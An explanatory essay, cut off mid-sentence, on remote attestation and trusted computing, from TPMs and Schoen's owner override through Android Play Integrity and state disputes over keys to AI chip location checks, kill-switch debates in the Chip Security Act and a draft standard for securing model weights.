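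Who will make the final decisions is in dispute. President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress and the Register, Shira Perlmutter, in May 2025. Perlmutter sued to keep her job, and Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration is still asking an appeals court to let it remove her while the case continues.

In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee, subject to Senate confirmation. In an EFF article, *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, Mullin (2026) argues that this would make the Office more political and weaken the few checks on it. Many regulators' heads are appointed this way, and voters can hold a president responsible for them. But the exemptions are Americans' main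 way to get legal permission to break a lock on their own device, and the bill would let a president who favoured the makers of the locks choose the Register.

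## Trusted computing and the owner's right to override

A console's lock stops unapproved programs from running on the console. Remote attestation, in which a computer reports what software it is running, also lets outsiders shut out a program that the owner's computer can run, by refusing to deal with that computer. The industry calls hardware that supports these reports "trusted computing," and people have argued since 2002 about whether owners should be able to falsify the reports.

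### How a TPM records and reports

On a PC the reports come from a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip or a protected part of the main processor. It holds keys that the owner can't extract, and it doesn't block anything at start-up. Each program that loads takes a hash of the next one and sends it to the TPM before starting it. The TPM adds the hash to a running record in one of its platform configuration registers (PCRs):

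$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{program}))$$

Here $\|$ means joining two values end to end. The register resets to zero when the machine restarts. Between restarts, software can add to it but can't set it to a chosen value. An alteration to the boot loader can't be hidden, because the program that runs before it has already recorded the loader's hash. Like start-up checks on phones, the record depends on protecting the first piece of firmware.

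A bank could use this record for remote attestation as follows:

1. The bank's server sends the PC a random number, so that the PC can't reuse an old report.
2. The TPM signs the number and the register values with one of its private keys.
3. The PC sends the result, a certificate for the TPM's key, and a log of the programs it loaded.
4. The server checks the signature, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the programs with its own allowlist.
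5. The server decides whether to deal with the PC.

Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, an essay for EFF, points out that when a bank checks the hash of a program on a PC, the bank judges whether the program is good, and the hash itself involves no such judgement. A program that isn't on the bank's list keeps running, but the PC can no longer reach the bank.

In 2003 some banks said they required Microsoft's browser. Customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the bank couldn't tell. A site that demanded attestation would get "the whole truth or a highly suspicious 'No Comment'", Schoen writes in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*. A Windows file server that demanded attestation could likewise refuse every computer that used Samba, a free program that lets non-Windows computers share files with Windows machines.

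A TPM can also seal a file's key, so the file opens only when the registers have the right values. Sealing protects a diary from a thief who copies the disk, but it could also stop a rival word processor from opening a document.

### The dispute over Palladium

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group led by Intel, wrote the specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The alliance became the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) in 2003, with Microsoft, IBM, HP and AMD among its members. Palladium was Microsoft's plan to build a protected section of Windows on TPM hardware.

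Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, put the first version of *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* online in June 2002. The expanded version, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), argues that the largest economic effect of trusted computing would be lock-in. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office already had to install another program, retrain its staff and convert its files. Under trusted computing, it would also need digital permission from each client that had sent it protected documents, and there might be a thousand of them. Anderson cited economists' finding that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch. A company that had run out of new customers could therefore still grow by making it harder for existing ones to leave.

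Anderson also expected censorship. Media players would download lists of pirated files and refuse to play them, and the same mechanism could block any document. He thought censorship would start with a court order against a picture of child abuse, then spread to libel and copyright cases, until a dictator's police could delete everything a dissident had written.

Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, his basic question is whose orders a computer should follow. He warned that programs would keep downloading new rules, so a user who had studied and accepted today's rules couldn't know what tomorrow's would be. He imagined a boss who emails a risky instruction that later becomes unreadable, and an employee who leaks evidence of wrongdoing to a reporter whose computer won't open it.

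The designers replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline to send a report or turn the chip off. They also said that existing programs would keep working and that copy protection wasn't their main aim. Some compared the chip to encryption, which governments had tried to restrict because criminals could use it. Schoen agreed with them that nothing in the specification stopped a PC from running any program, and that IBM researchers had already published free software for using the chip with Linux.

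Anderson and Schoen gave much the same answer to the claim that attestation was voluntary. They argued that an owner who turns the chip off loses access to every file and service that requires it. This argument is strong only if many services require attestation, so the dispute depended largely on how many would.

Intel drafted a policy on owners' choices for its own trusted computing hardware. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, called the policy useful but said it couldn't prevent abuse, even if owners had to opt in. EFF (2004) noted that the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), in its own design principles, acknowledged both a shift in the balance of power within the PC and new threats to competition.

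### What became of the predictions

Microsoft scaled back Palladium from 2004. The main part to survive into Windows Vista was BitLocker, which encrypts the disk and uses the TPM to protect the key. *Trusted Computing 2.0* (2011), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Anderson's research group, says the initiative "petered out after widespread opposition".

Anderson warned that by 2008 the costs of turning trusted computing off might be "simply intolerable". But most PC owners could ignore their TPM for well over a decade, and rival programs can still open Word documents. Stallman conceded that by 2015 the TPM had been "a total failure" as a basis for copy protection, and that the TPMs then in PCs were "not dangerous".

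The critics can reasonably say that their warnings helped to stop the plan. But the plan was also hard to carry out on PCs, because a PC's start-up record covers firmware and drivers from dozens of companies, and a bank would have had to recognize an enormous number of harmless combinations. The critics were closer to right about phones, which are much more uniform. Anderson had worried that in perhaps ten years, people without an approved machine would find it inconvenient to pay online. It took longer than that, but people who replace the version of Android that came with their phone now have roughly this problem.

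TPMs became standard, and Windows 11 has required one since its release in 2021. Stallman changed his verdict again in 2022, arguing that the newer TPM does support remote attestation and that Android was already using attestation to shut out modified systems.

### Schoen's owner override

Schoen wanted to keep the TPM but make one change, which would let an owner who was physically present at the machine have the chip sign a report as if its registers held values the owner chose. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) describes an early outline of the idea, and Schoen published the full proposal a year later.

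If a bank accepted only standard Windows, a customer running a modified Linux could enter the owner's password at the keyboard and choose the values that standard Windows would produce. The TPM would sign them, and the bank would receive a validly signed but false report that the computer was running standard Windows.

A virus couldn't do this, because it has neither the password nor a hand to put on the keyboard. The report would therefore still reveal changes that somebody had made without the owner's knowledge. If a company owned its employees' computers, the company would hold the password, so it could still check what they ran. Schoen's comparison comes out roughly as follows:

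| Use of attestation | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a virus that has changed the software | Works | Works |
| Checking an organisation's own computers | Works | Works |
| Refusing rival browsers or compatible programs | Works | The owner can get round it |
| Copy protection, forced upgrades, tying a file to one machine | Works | The owner can get round it |
| Stopping cheats in online games | Works | Fails |
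| Trusting a stranger's PC with part of a calculation | Works | Fails |
| Protecting owners from their own mistakes | Works | Hard to enforce |

The difference between a virus and an owner also shows in the probabilities. Let $A$ be the approved software. The value of a report to the server depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{report of } A \mid A \text{ is running})}{P(\text{report of } A \mid \text{something else is running})}$$

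If only a virus could have changed the software, the probability that a changed machine reports $A$ is close to zero, and the report is strong evidence that nothing has changed. But an owner with something to hide will always choose to report $A$, which raises that probability to 1. If honest machines always report $A$ too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the server gains no information about what that owner is running.

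*Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog, welcomed the proposal for an owner override and said it would preserve most of the security benefits. A reader, Jordan Lampe, asked why the industry needed to provide an override when people had modified games consoles so quickly. But most consoles went unbroken for a year or more, and an owner who relies on someone else's hack cannot be sure it will still work after the next update. The companies resisted the proposal, and TPMs still have no owner override.

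Schoen argued that an override would take nothing away from anyone, since in 2003 nobody could yet rely on a stranger's computer. That argument is weaker now. *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released in 2025, requires PC players to turn on a TPM and Secure Boot as part of its anti-cheat measures. An override would let cheaters make their machines report whatever they liked, which would annoy many honest players. A phone scammer might also talk a frightened customer through the override. Google's 24-hour wait for unregistered Android apps is meant to defeat this kind of scam.

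A bank that wants to keep out viruses and a software company that wants to keep out competitors send the same request, so a TPM can't distinguish between them. An owner who can defeat an abusive request can also defeat a justified one, so a gate that has to bind its owner can't include Schoen's override. For example, an inspector checking what a company's AI chips were running couldn't rely on a report that the company could edit. Letting PC owners enrol their own Secure Boot keys doesn't protect them from abusive requests, because they can run other software but can't conceal it from a server that requests a report. If owners can't have an override, they need some protection against the gatekeeper other than the chip itself.

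### Conditions from New Zealand and Germany

New Zealand's government approached the problem as an owner of computers. According to Computerworld New Zealand, its e-government unit warned agencies not to turn on a Microsoft feature that restricted who could read a document, because this might stop them from meeting their duties under laws on official information, archives and privacy. For example, an agency couldn't release records to the public if it was unable to open them.

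The State Services Commission's *Trusted Computing and Digital Rights Management Principles & Policies* (2006) set out four principles and 13 policies for government agencies. Several of the policies deal directly with the critics' fears:

- Public business must not rely on information with restrictions imposed by outsiders unless the government has given informed consent.
- Once an agency has accepted such restrictions, nobody may change them without its agreement.
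- If an agency restricts its own information, a designated independent agency must be able to take full control of the access rights.
- An agency may use a trusted computing system only if a specification documents everything the system sends and receives, including attestations, and what triggers it. The system must send nothing else, and the agency must be able to opt out of anything the government finds unacceptable.

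The commission added that a competent authority should verify the system against its specification. The State Services Commission's *Trusted Computing and Digital Rights Management Standards and Guidelines* (2007) later set out detailed standards.

The third of these policies is a form of override, but unlike Schoen's, it gives the power to a separate public body, so an official who wants to hide a document can't simply unlock it or lock it up for good. The rules bind only New Zealand's agencies, however. A government can refuse to buy a product that breaks them, but an ordinary customer who made the same demands would probably have to buy another computer.

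German politicians were asking about the TPM and Palladium by 2003, when the government answered a parliamentary question recorded in the Bundestag's *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (2003). In November 2012, the Interior Ministry published a white paper with conditions for private owners as well. FSFE (2012), the Free Software Foundation's European sister organisation, quotes the main ones. Owners must have complete control of the trusted computing functions in their devices, and may hand that control to others only by "conscious and informed consent". Manufacturers must deliver devices with these functions turned off, and owners must be able to turn them off again later without harming hardware or software that doesn't use them.

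Windows 8 PCs had gone on sale the month before with Secure Boot enabled. The white paper urged manufacturers to change their products but did not require them to. Eight months later, Kirschner (2013), FSFE's German coordinator, wrote to the consumer protection minister that manufacturers had not reacted.

Even if they had, the conditions would have protected only software that doesn't use trusted computing. An owner who turned the functions off would have kept a working word processor, but a bank could still have demanded attestation and refused to serve that owner.

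### Play Integrity and GrapheneOS

Android apps that check the phone they are running on usually do so through Google's Play Integrity, the successor to SafetyNet, which Google closed in January 2025. Google judges the device and sends the app a verdict at one or more levels, whereas a TPM's report lists programs and leaves the recipient to judge them. The basic level requires little more than a physical Android device, which Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* says may be uncertified. The "device" and "strong" levels require a system that Google has certified.

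A bank that uses these verdicts doesn't need its own allowlist, because Google keeps one for everybody. This is convenient, and it gives Google a great deal of influence over which versions of Android people can use.

GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy and security, isn't on the list. Its developers say that Google's check enforces the licensing of Google's apps rather than security. For example, a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails the strongest check. A phone with Android 12 or older can pass it without any recent security updates, while newer versions need one from the past year (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*).

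The project's preferred alternative, set out in GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, uses a function built into Android phones:

1. The app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a key and a certificate for it.
2. The certificate identifies the app and the key that signed the operating system, and gives the date of the system's last security update.
3. The app's server checks the certificate and a list of revoked keys.
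4. If the phone runs an alternative system, the server looks for that system's key on its own allowlist. GrapheneOS publishes its keys for 21 Pixel models.

This method would let a bank accept GrapheneOS without Google's approval and still reject a phone that somebody had tampered with. But each bank would have to decide which small operating systems to trust and keep its list up to date, for perhaps a handful of customers. Google would also keep some of its power. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers not to fully trust a certificate unless its chain ends at Google's root key, but GrapheneOS says that key attestation can work with other roots too.

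In March 2026 the European phone maker Volla, together with the developers of two other Android versions, Murena and iodé, announced UnifiedAttestation, which Android Authority describes as a free, open-source replacement for Google's checks. The shared system would spare banks the work of keeping separate lists. GrapheneOS refused to join, calling the system centralized and anti-competitive because its members could approve their own products and exclude others. The same objection would apply to almost any shared allowlist that includes its members' own products.

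The number of services that block GrapheneOS users grew during 2026. In August the financial app Revolut was again blocking some of them, although it still supported Android 9, released in 2018 (Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*). Some Volkswagen owners could no longer control their cars from their phones. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) quotes Volkswagen's explanation that its app "relies on security-relevant system components and certified Android standards".

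Government software is harder to avoid than a car maker's app. The Android app for the EU's Digital Identity Wallet enforces Play Integrity, and in February 2025 users asked its developers to remove the check. The EU's age-verification app, meant to let people prove they are over a certain age without revealing who they are, drew a similar complaint on its public code page, titled *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, quotes a report that one of the app's maintainers confirmed that attestation tied to the phone's hardware was mandatory. The developers have a reason to require it, since otherwise an adult could copy the proof and give it to any number of children. But a phone can keep a key in protected hardware without Google approving the whole operating system.

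The harm from exclusion depends on what alternatives owners have. Google Wallet's contactless payments don't work on GrapheneOS anywhere, but European owners can use Curve Pay or, in many cases, their own bank's app. North Americans, who make up about 35% of GrapheneOS users, have few alternatives.

GrapheneOS has threatened legal action under EU law against contractors that block it on behalf of banks and governments. In November it also accused Google of threatening phone makers' licences for Google's apps to keep them from working with GrapheneOS, and asked for introductions to US prosecutors (Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*). These are the project's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Motorola is going ahead with a phone that will support GrapheneOS in 2027, so any pressure hasn't worked on every manufacturer.

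### Attestation for websites

In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites run a similar check by requesting a signed verdict from the browser on the visitor's device and software. The proposal closely resembled the first abuse on Schoen's list twenty years earlier, and Mozilla and several other browser makers opposed it.

The engineers had seen the danger and considered a "holdback", in which browsers would withhold the verdict from a site for a small share of visitors, perhaps 5 or 10%. With a 5% holdback, a shop with a million honest visitors would lose 50,000 of them if it turned away everyone without a verdict. It could still use the other verdicts to estimate how much of its traffic was fraudulent. Unlike Schoen's override, a holdback wouldn't require false reports, and it would discourage sites from excluding visitors without making it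 impossible. It would also let some cheats through, because a site couldn't distinguish them from visitors whose verdicts the browser had withheld.

Google abandoned the proposal that November and kept only a narrower version for media inside Android apps. But attestation has continued to spread. Apple is bringing its app-checking service, App Attest, to the Mac, and Tsai quotes a developer who was pleased to be able to use it to protect an app's servers. Sneddon (2026), in *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks*, reports that Mozilla is adding support for Play Integrity to its Android browser. In July 2026, Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, attacked reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, an experimental Google service that will let companies block people who use versions of Android without Google's software.

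## Disputes between states over keys held abroad

When the EU's identity wallet app relies on Google's assessment of a phone, a European public service depends on an American company's list. A phone owner who objects can do little, but a government can pay for a rival system or pass a law that forces the company that controls the list to approve what the government wants. That company's own government can also order it to cut off foreign users.

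### China's rivals to Wi-Fi security and the TPM

Early Wi-Fi used an encryption method with well-known weaknesses, and in May 2003 China published its own replacement, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Under WAPI, a laptop and a wireless access point both send certificates to an authentication server, which checks them before the two can connect. The government announced that wireless equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI from December 2003, with a transition period until June 2004.

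WAPI relied on an encryption algorithm that China's government disclosed only to about two dozen domestic companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them and possibly show its product plans to a competitor. Intel said it would miss the June deadline and stop shipping its wireless chips to China. In March 2004 three senior US officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to Beijing to object, and in April China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

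China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. It published the algorithm in January 2006, but in March the world's national standards bodies rejected WAPI and approved the repaired version of ordinary Wi-Fi security. China's market was still big enough to get WAPI into foreign phones. The first iPhones officially sold there, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and the version that added it in 2010 also supported WAPI. But most networks in China seem to have gone on using ordinary Wi-Fi security.

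China did better with its alternative to the American-led trusted platform module (TPM). The country already restricted imports of foreign encryption. In late 2007 its cryptography regulator published a specification for a Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which does much the same job as the TPM but uses Chinese algorithms. Lenovo and other Chinese manufacturers put it in some of their PCs.

The two designs later moved closer together. The next version of the international specification, TPM 2.0, let chips support different sets of algorithms, including China's, and Chinese companies now make TPMs. This compromise was possible partly because TPMs don't depend on a single worldwide root key. Each manufacturer certifies its own chips, and whoever receives a chip's report decides which manufacturers to trust. A similar compromise over Secure Boot would have been much harder, because nearly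 every PC relies on Microsoft's keys.

### Huawei without Google, and Russian banks without certificates

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a listed firm without a licence. Google stopped licensing its services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's open-source core, but it lost Google's app store, Maps, Gmail and the background services that many other companies' apps need. Phones already approved kept these services, but the Mate 30, launched that September, came without them.

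Google argued against the cut-off, warning US officials that a separate Huawei version of Android would be easier to hack and so a security risk in itself, the Financial Times reported in June 2019. Although Google controlled the list, the US government decided whether Huawei could be on it.

Huawei expanded its own app store and background services, offered developers a $1 billion fund, and announced an operating system called HarmonyOS. HarmonyOS phones could run Android apps for several years, but a version released in late 2024 can't, so developers have to write separate apps for it.

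This worked in China, where most of Google's services were unavailable anyway. By early 2024 HarmonyOS had a slightly larger share of Chinese phone sales than Apple's iOS. In Europe, Huawei went from one of the leading brands to a marginal one. It's hard to say how much of that decline came from losing Google's services, because in 2020 the United States also cut Huawei off from the factories that made its best chips.

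After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western certificate authorities (CAs) stopped serving some sanctioned Russian organisations, including large banks, and revoked some of their website certificates. Browsers warn users against visiting a site without a valid certificate. The Russian government set up its own CA that March. It did this quickly because anyone can generate a root key in minutes.

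The main foreign browsers didn't accept that key, but Russia's Yandex Browser did. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, told its customers to switch to a Russian browser or install the state's root certificate themselves. Customers who installed the certificate could bank online again, but they also gave the state the technical ability to impersonate other websites to them.

### RuStore and the law that made it compulsory

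Russia has also used the law to get its own app store onto foreign phones. The Russian internet company VK launched RuStore in May 2022 with the digital ministry's support, after sanctioned banks' apps had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores. The government then required manufacturers to preinstall RuStore on new Android phones. Since September 2025 the law has forbidden restrictions on installing or using RuStore. A phone with such a restriction counts as defective, so the buyer can return it.

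Android manufacturers could comply easily because Android already permits other stores. RuStore now has tens of millions of users. Apple did not open the iPhone to RuStore when the law took effect. It had stopped sales in Russia in March 2022, so Russian shops that imported iPhones would bear most of the cost of returns. Apple has nonetheless removed many apps from its Russian store at the authorities' request. Removing an app is a small concession for Apple, whereas admitting a rival store would mean giving up its control over what Russian iPhones accept.

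### Article 45 and the browsers' certificate lists

The EU has also compelled admission to a trusted list, and has a better claim to be protecting the public. Browser makers, most of the big ones American, decide which certificate authorities (CAs) their browsers accept. Article 45 of the EU's revised eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, in force since May 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which come from companies that EU governments supervise. Browsers must also show users the verified identity of the site's owner.

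Security researchers were alarmed because a CA that a browser trusts for encryption can issue a certificate for any website. Someone who has a false certificate for an email service and controls a victim's connection can read the victim's mail without triggering a warning. This happened in 2011, when a hacker broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used that certificate to spy on around 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs, even though Dutch government websites relied on it, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

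States have also sought this power openly. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government root certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic. Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate.

Drafts of Article 45 would have stopped browser makers from imposing security requirements beyond those in EU standards. In November 2023 several hundred researchers signed an open letter opposing this restriction. The article became law, but the final text lets browser makers keep their own rules for encryption and for checking who controls a web address. A site could satisfy both the article and the browser makers' rules by using two certificates: an ordinary one for encryption, which the browser maker polices, and a qualified one used only to display the owner's identity.

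A browser maker that has well-founded concerns about a qualified certificate can take precautions against it, but must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its status, it asks the browser maker to lift the precautions. But if a government had misused a certificate, its own supervisor might be the one to investigate.

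### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

China has worried that others could control the AI chips it buys. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with less computing power than its best chips to satisfy US export rules. The United States blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and submit documents.

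The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking features. It also said American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It was partly addressing Washington, where some people wanted such switches in exported chips. Nvidia argued that the switches would give hackers a way in.

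This argument is sensible, but it couldn't settle China's question, because a buyer can test a chip for months without establishing that it has no hidden function. Nvidia also signs firmware that outsiders can't replace, as the developers of the Nouveau graphics driver found. Even a buyer who trusted today's firmware would therefore have to trust the next update.

In the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told China's biggest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for them, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese AI chips, and that those in early construction had to remove foreign ones.

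In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, with a 25% fee for the US government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

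China probably had other reasons for its decisions besides security, since they also helped Chinese chip makers. Chinese buyers also seem less worried about backdoors than their government. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and those chips have the same hidden functions, if any, as legally imported ones.

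### What the Chip Security Act would require

The American proposal behind much of this argument is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to detect smuggling. In June 2026 one of its sponsors offered a version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the commerce secretary require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data centre chips sent abroad. The term covers:

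- regular inspections or stocktaking at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from a reliable company, usually an American one that controls the chips, that all of them are accounted for
- software that checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with a trusted server
- anything else that the secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination

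None of the listed methods checks what a chip is running, so a chip in the right building could train any model its owner liked. If a check couldn't confirm that a chip was where it should be, somebody might have to report this to the Commerce Department, but the chip would keep working. The bill is therefore closer to remote attestation than to an execution gate. The secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which some foreign customers may dislike almost as much as a switch.

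The clause on kill switches is weaker than the plain prohibition a nervous foreign buyer would want. It provides only that nothing in the act "may be construed to direct" the secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) The clause doesn't forbid such mechanisms, and another clause preserves the secretary's other enforcement powers. Within two years the secretary must also examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and may later require stronger mechanisms.

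The secretary also has considerable discretion to require less. The text a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text requires them only to the extent consistent with the secretary's recommendations. It also lets the secretary waive the requirements under certain conditions, for instance if they unduly burden American competitiveness and too many foreign chips escape similar rules.

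The basic requirement would take effect up to a year after the act became law, and the stronger mechanisms could take up to four years. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks very powerful AI will arrive before some of these deadlines. Rehman is also right that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so a smuggler with a month's notice could borrow chips for the day of the inspection.

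### From the March vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, though accounts differ on this.

That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, it and other industry groups had already asked for a full feasibility study before any legislation.

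Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes Foster summarizing the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wanted the bill to pass and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's announcement at the end of the month made his account much easier to believe.

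On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no date for the requirement to begin. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of its products, and the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

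Nvidia was under heavy pressure by then, including an investigation into its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of diverting chips. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but said no company could stop it alone.

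The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The package includes an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, limits on chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act.

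China objected in July, when lawmakers first moved to add the three measures, and called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. As of December 4, however, the negotiators had not released the final text, and the kill-switch clause could still change.

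### What a location check can establish

In a 2026 report, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, judged each method on whether outsiders could verify it and whether it was accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained in Tavenner's interview that physical inspections and signal-based location checks met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip, such as GPS, did not.

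The signal-based check, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, uses the speed of light. It works roughly as follows, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal.
2. The chip replies with proof of its identity, which it produces with a key built into the hardware.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

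If the round trip takes time $t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, the distance $d$ from the server to the chip can't be more than

$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}$$

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless somebody has copied its key to a machine near the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can also delay replies from a nearby chip.

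In practice the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

The equipment seems cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

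CSET compared the signal-based check with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips for the same money in any of them. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results, and acknowledged that the signal-based check had serious limitations. The check would give investigators leads and make smugglers spend money on evading it, but Feldgoise thought nobody could know how much smuggling this would deter.

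A location check also can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. In November the Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian office, told Martin that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. Rudometkin would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. Such customers may accept tracking more readily than Beijing did if the alternative is going without the chips.

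### When the Pentagon distrusted an American vendor

The US government has made a similar complaint about one of its own suppliers. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

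China's regulator had raised much the same worry about Nvidia, that a vendor could still affect the product after the customer came to depend on it. An AI chip with rules that its maker can update would give the maker this influence by design. American officials who wanted to sell such chips abroad would have to explain why foreign governments should accept a risk the Pentagon had refused to accept from an American company.

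The September ruling still stood in mid-November, but it may not be final. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

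## What an AI chip could check before it runs a program

The location checks in the Chip Security Act would still let an AI chip run any program. Researchers have also designed chips that would refuse some work, and the designs differ mainly in what the chip checks. The chip could check for a signature on the program, a licence for a certain amount of work, a record of what the program has computed so far, or a proof about what the program will do.

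### Signed programs inside one company

The design closest to existing practice is one that an AI company would apply to itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), still a first draft, describes how a company could protect its most powerful models from the world's most capable state hackers, a level of protection called Security Level 5 (SL5). Such hackers would want a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

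The draft puts every machine that handles the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. A program gets in like this:

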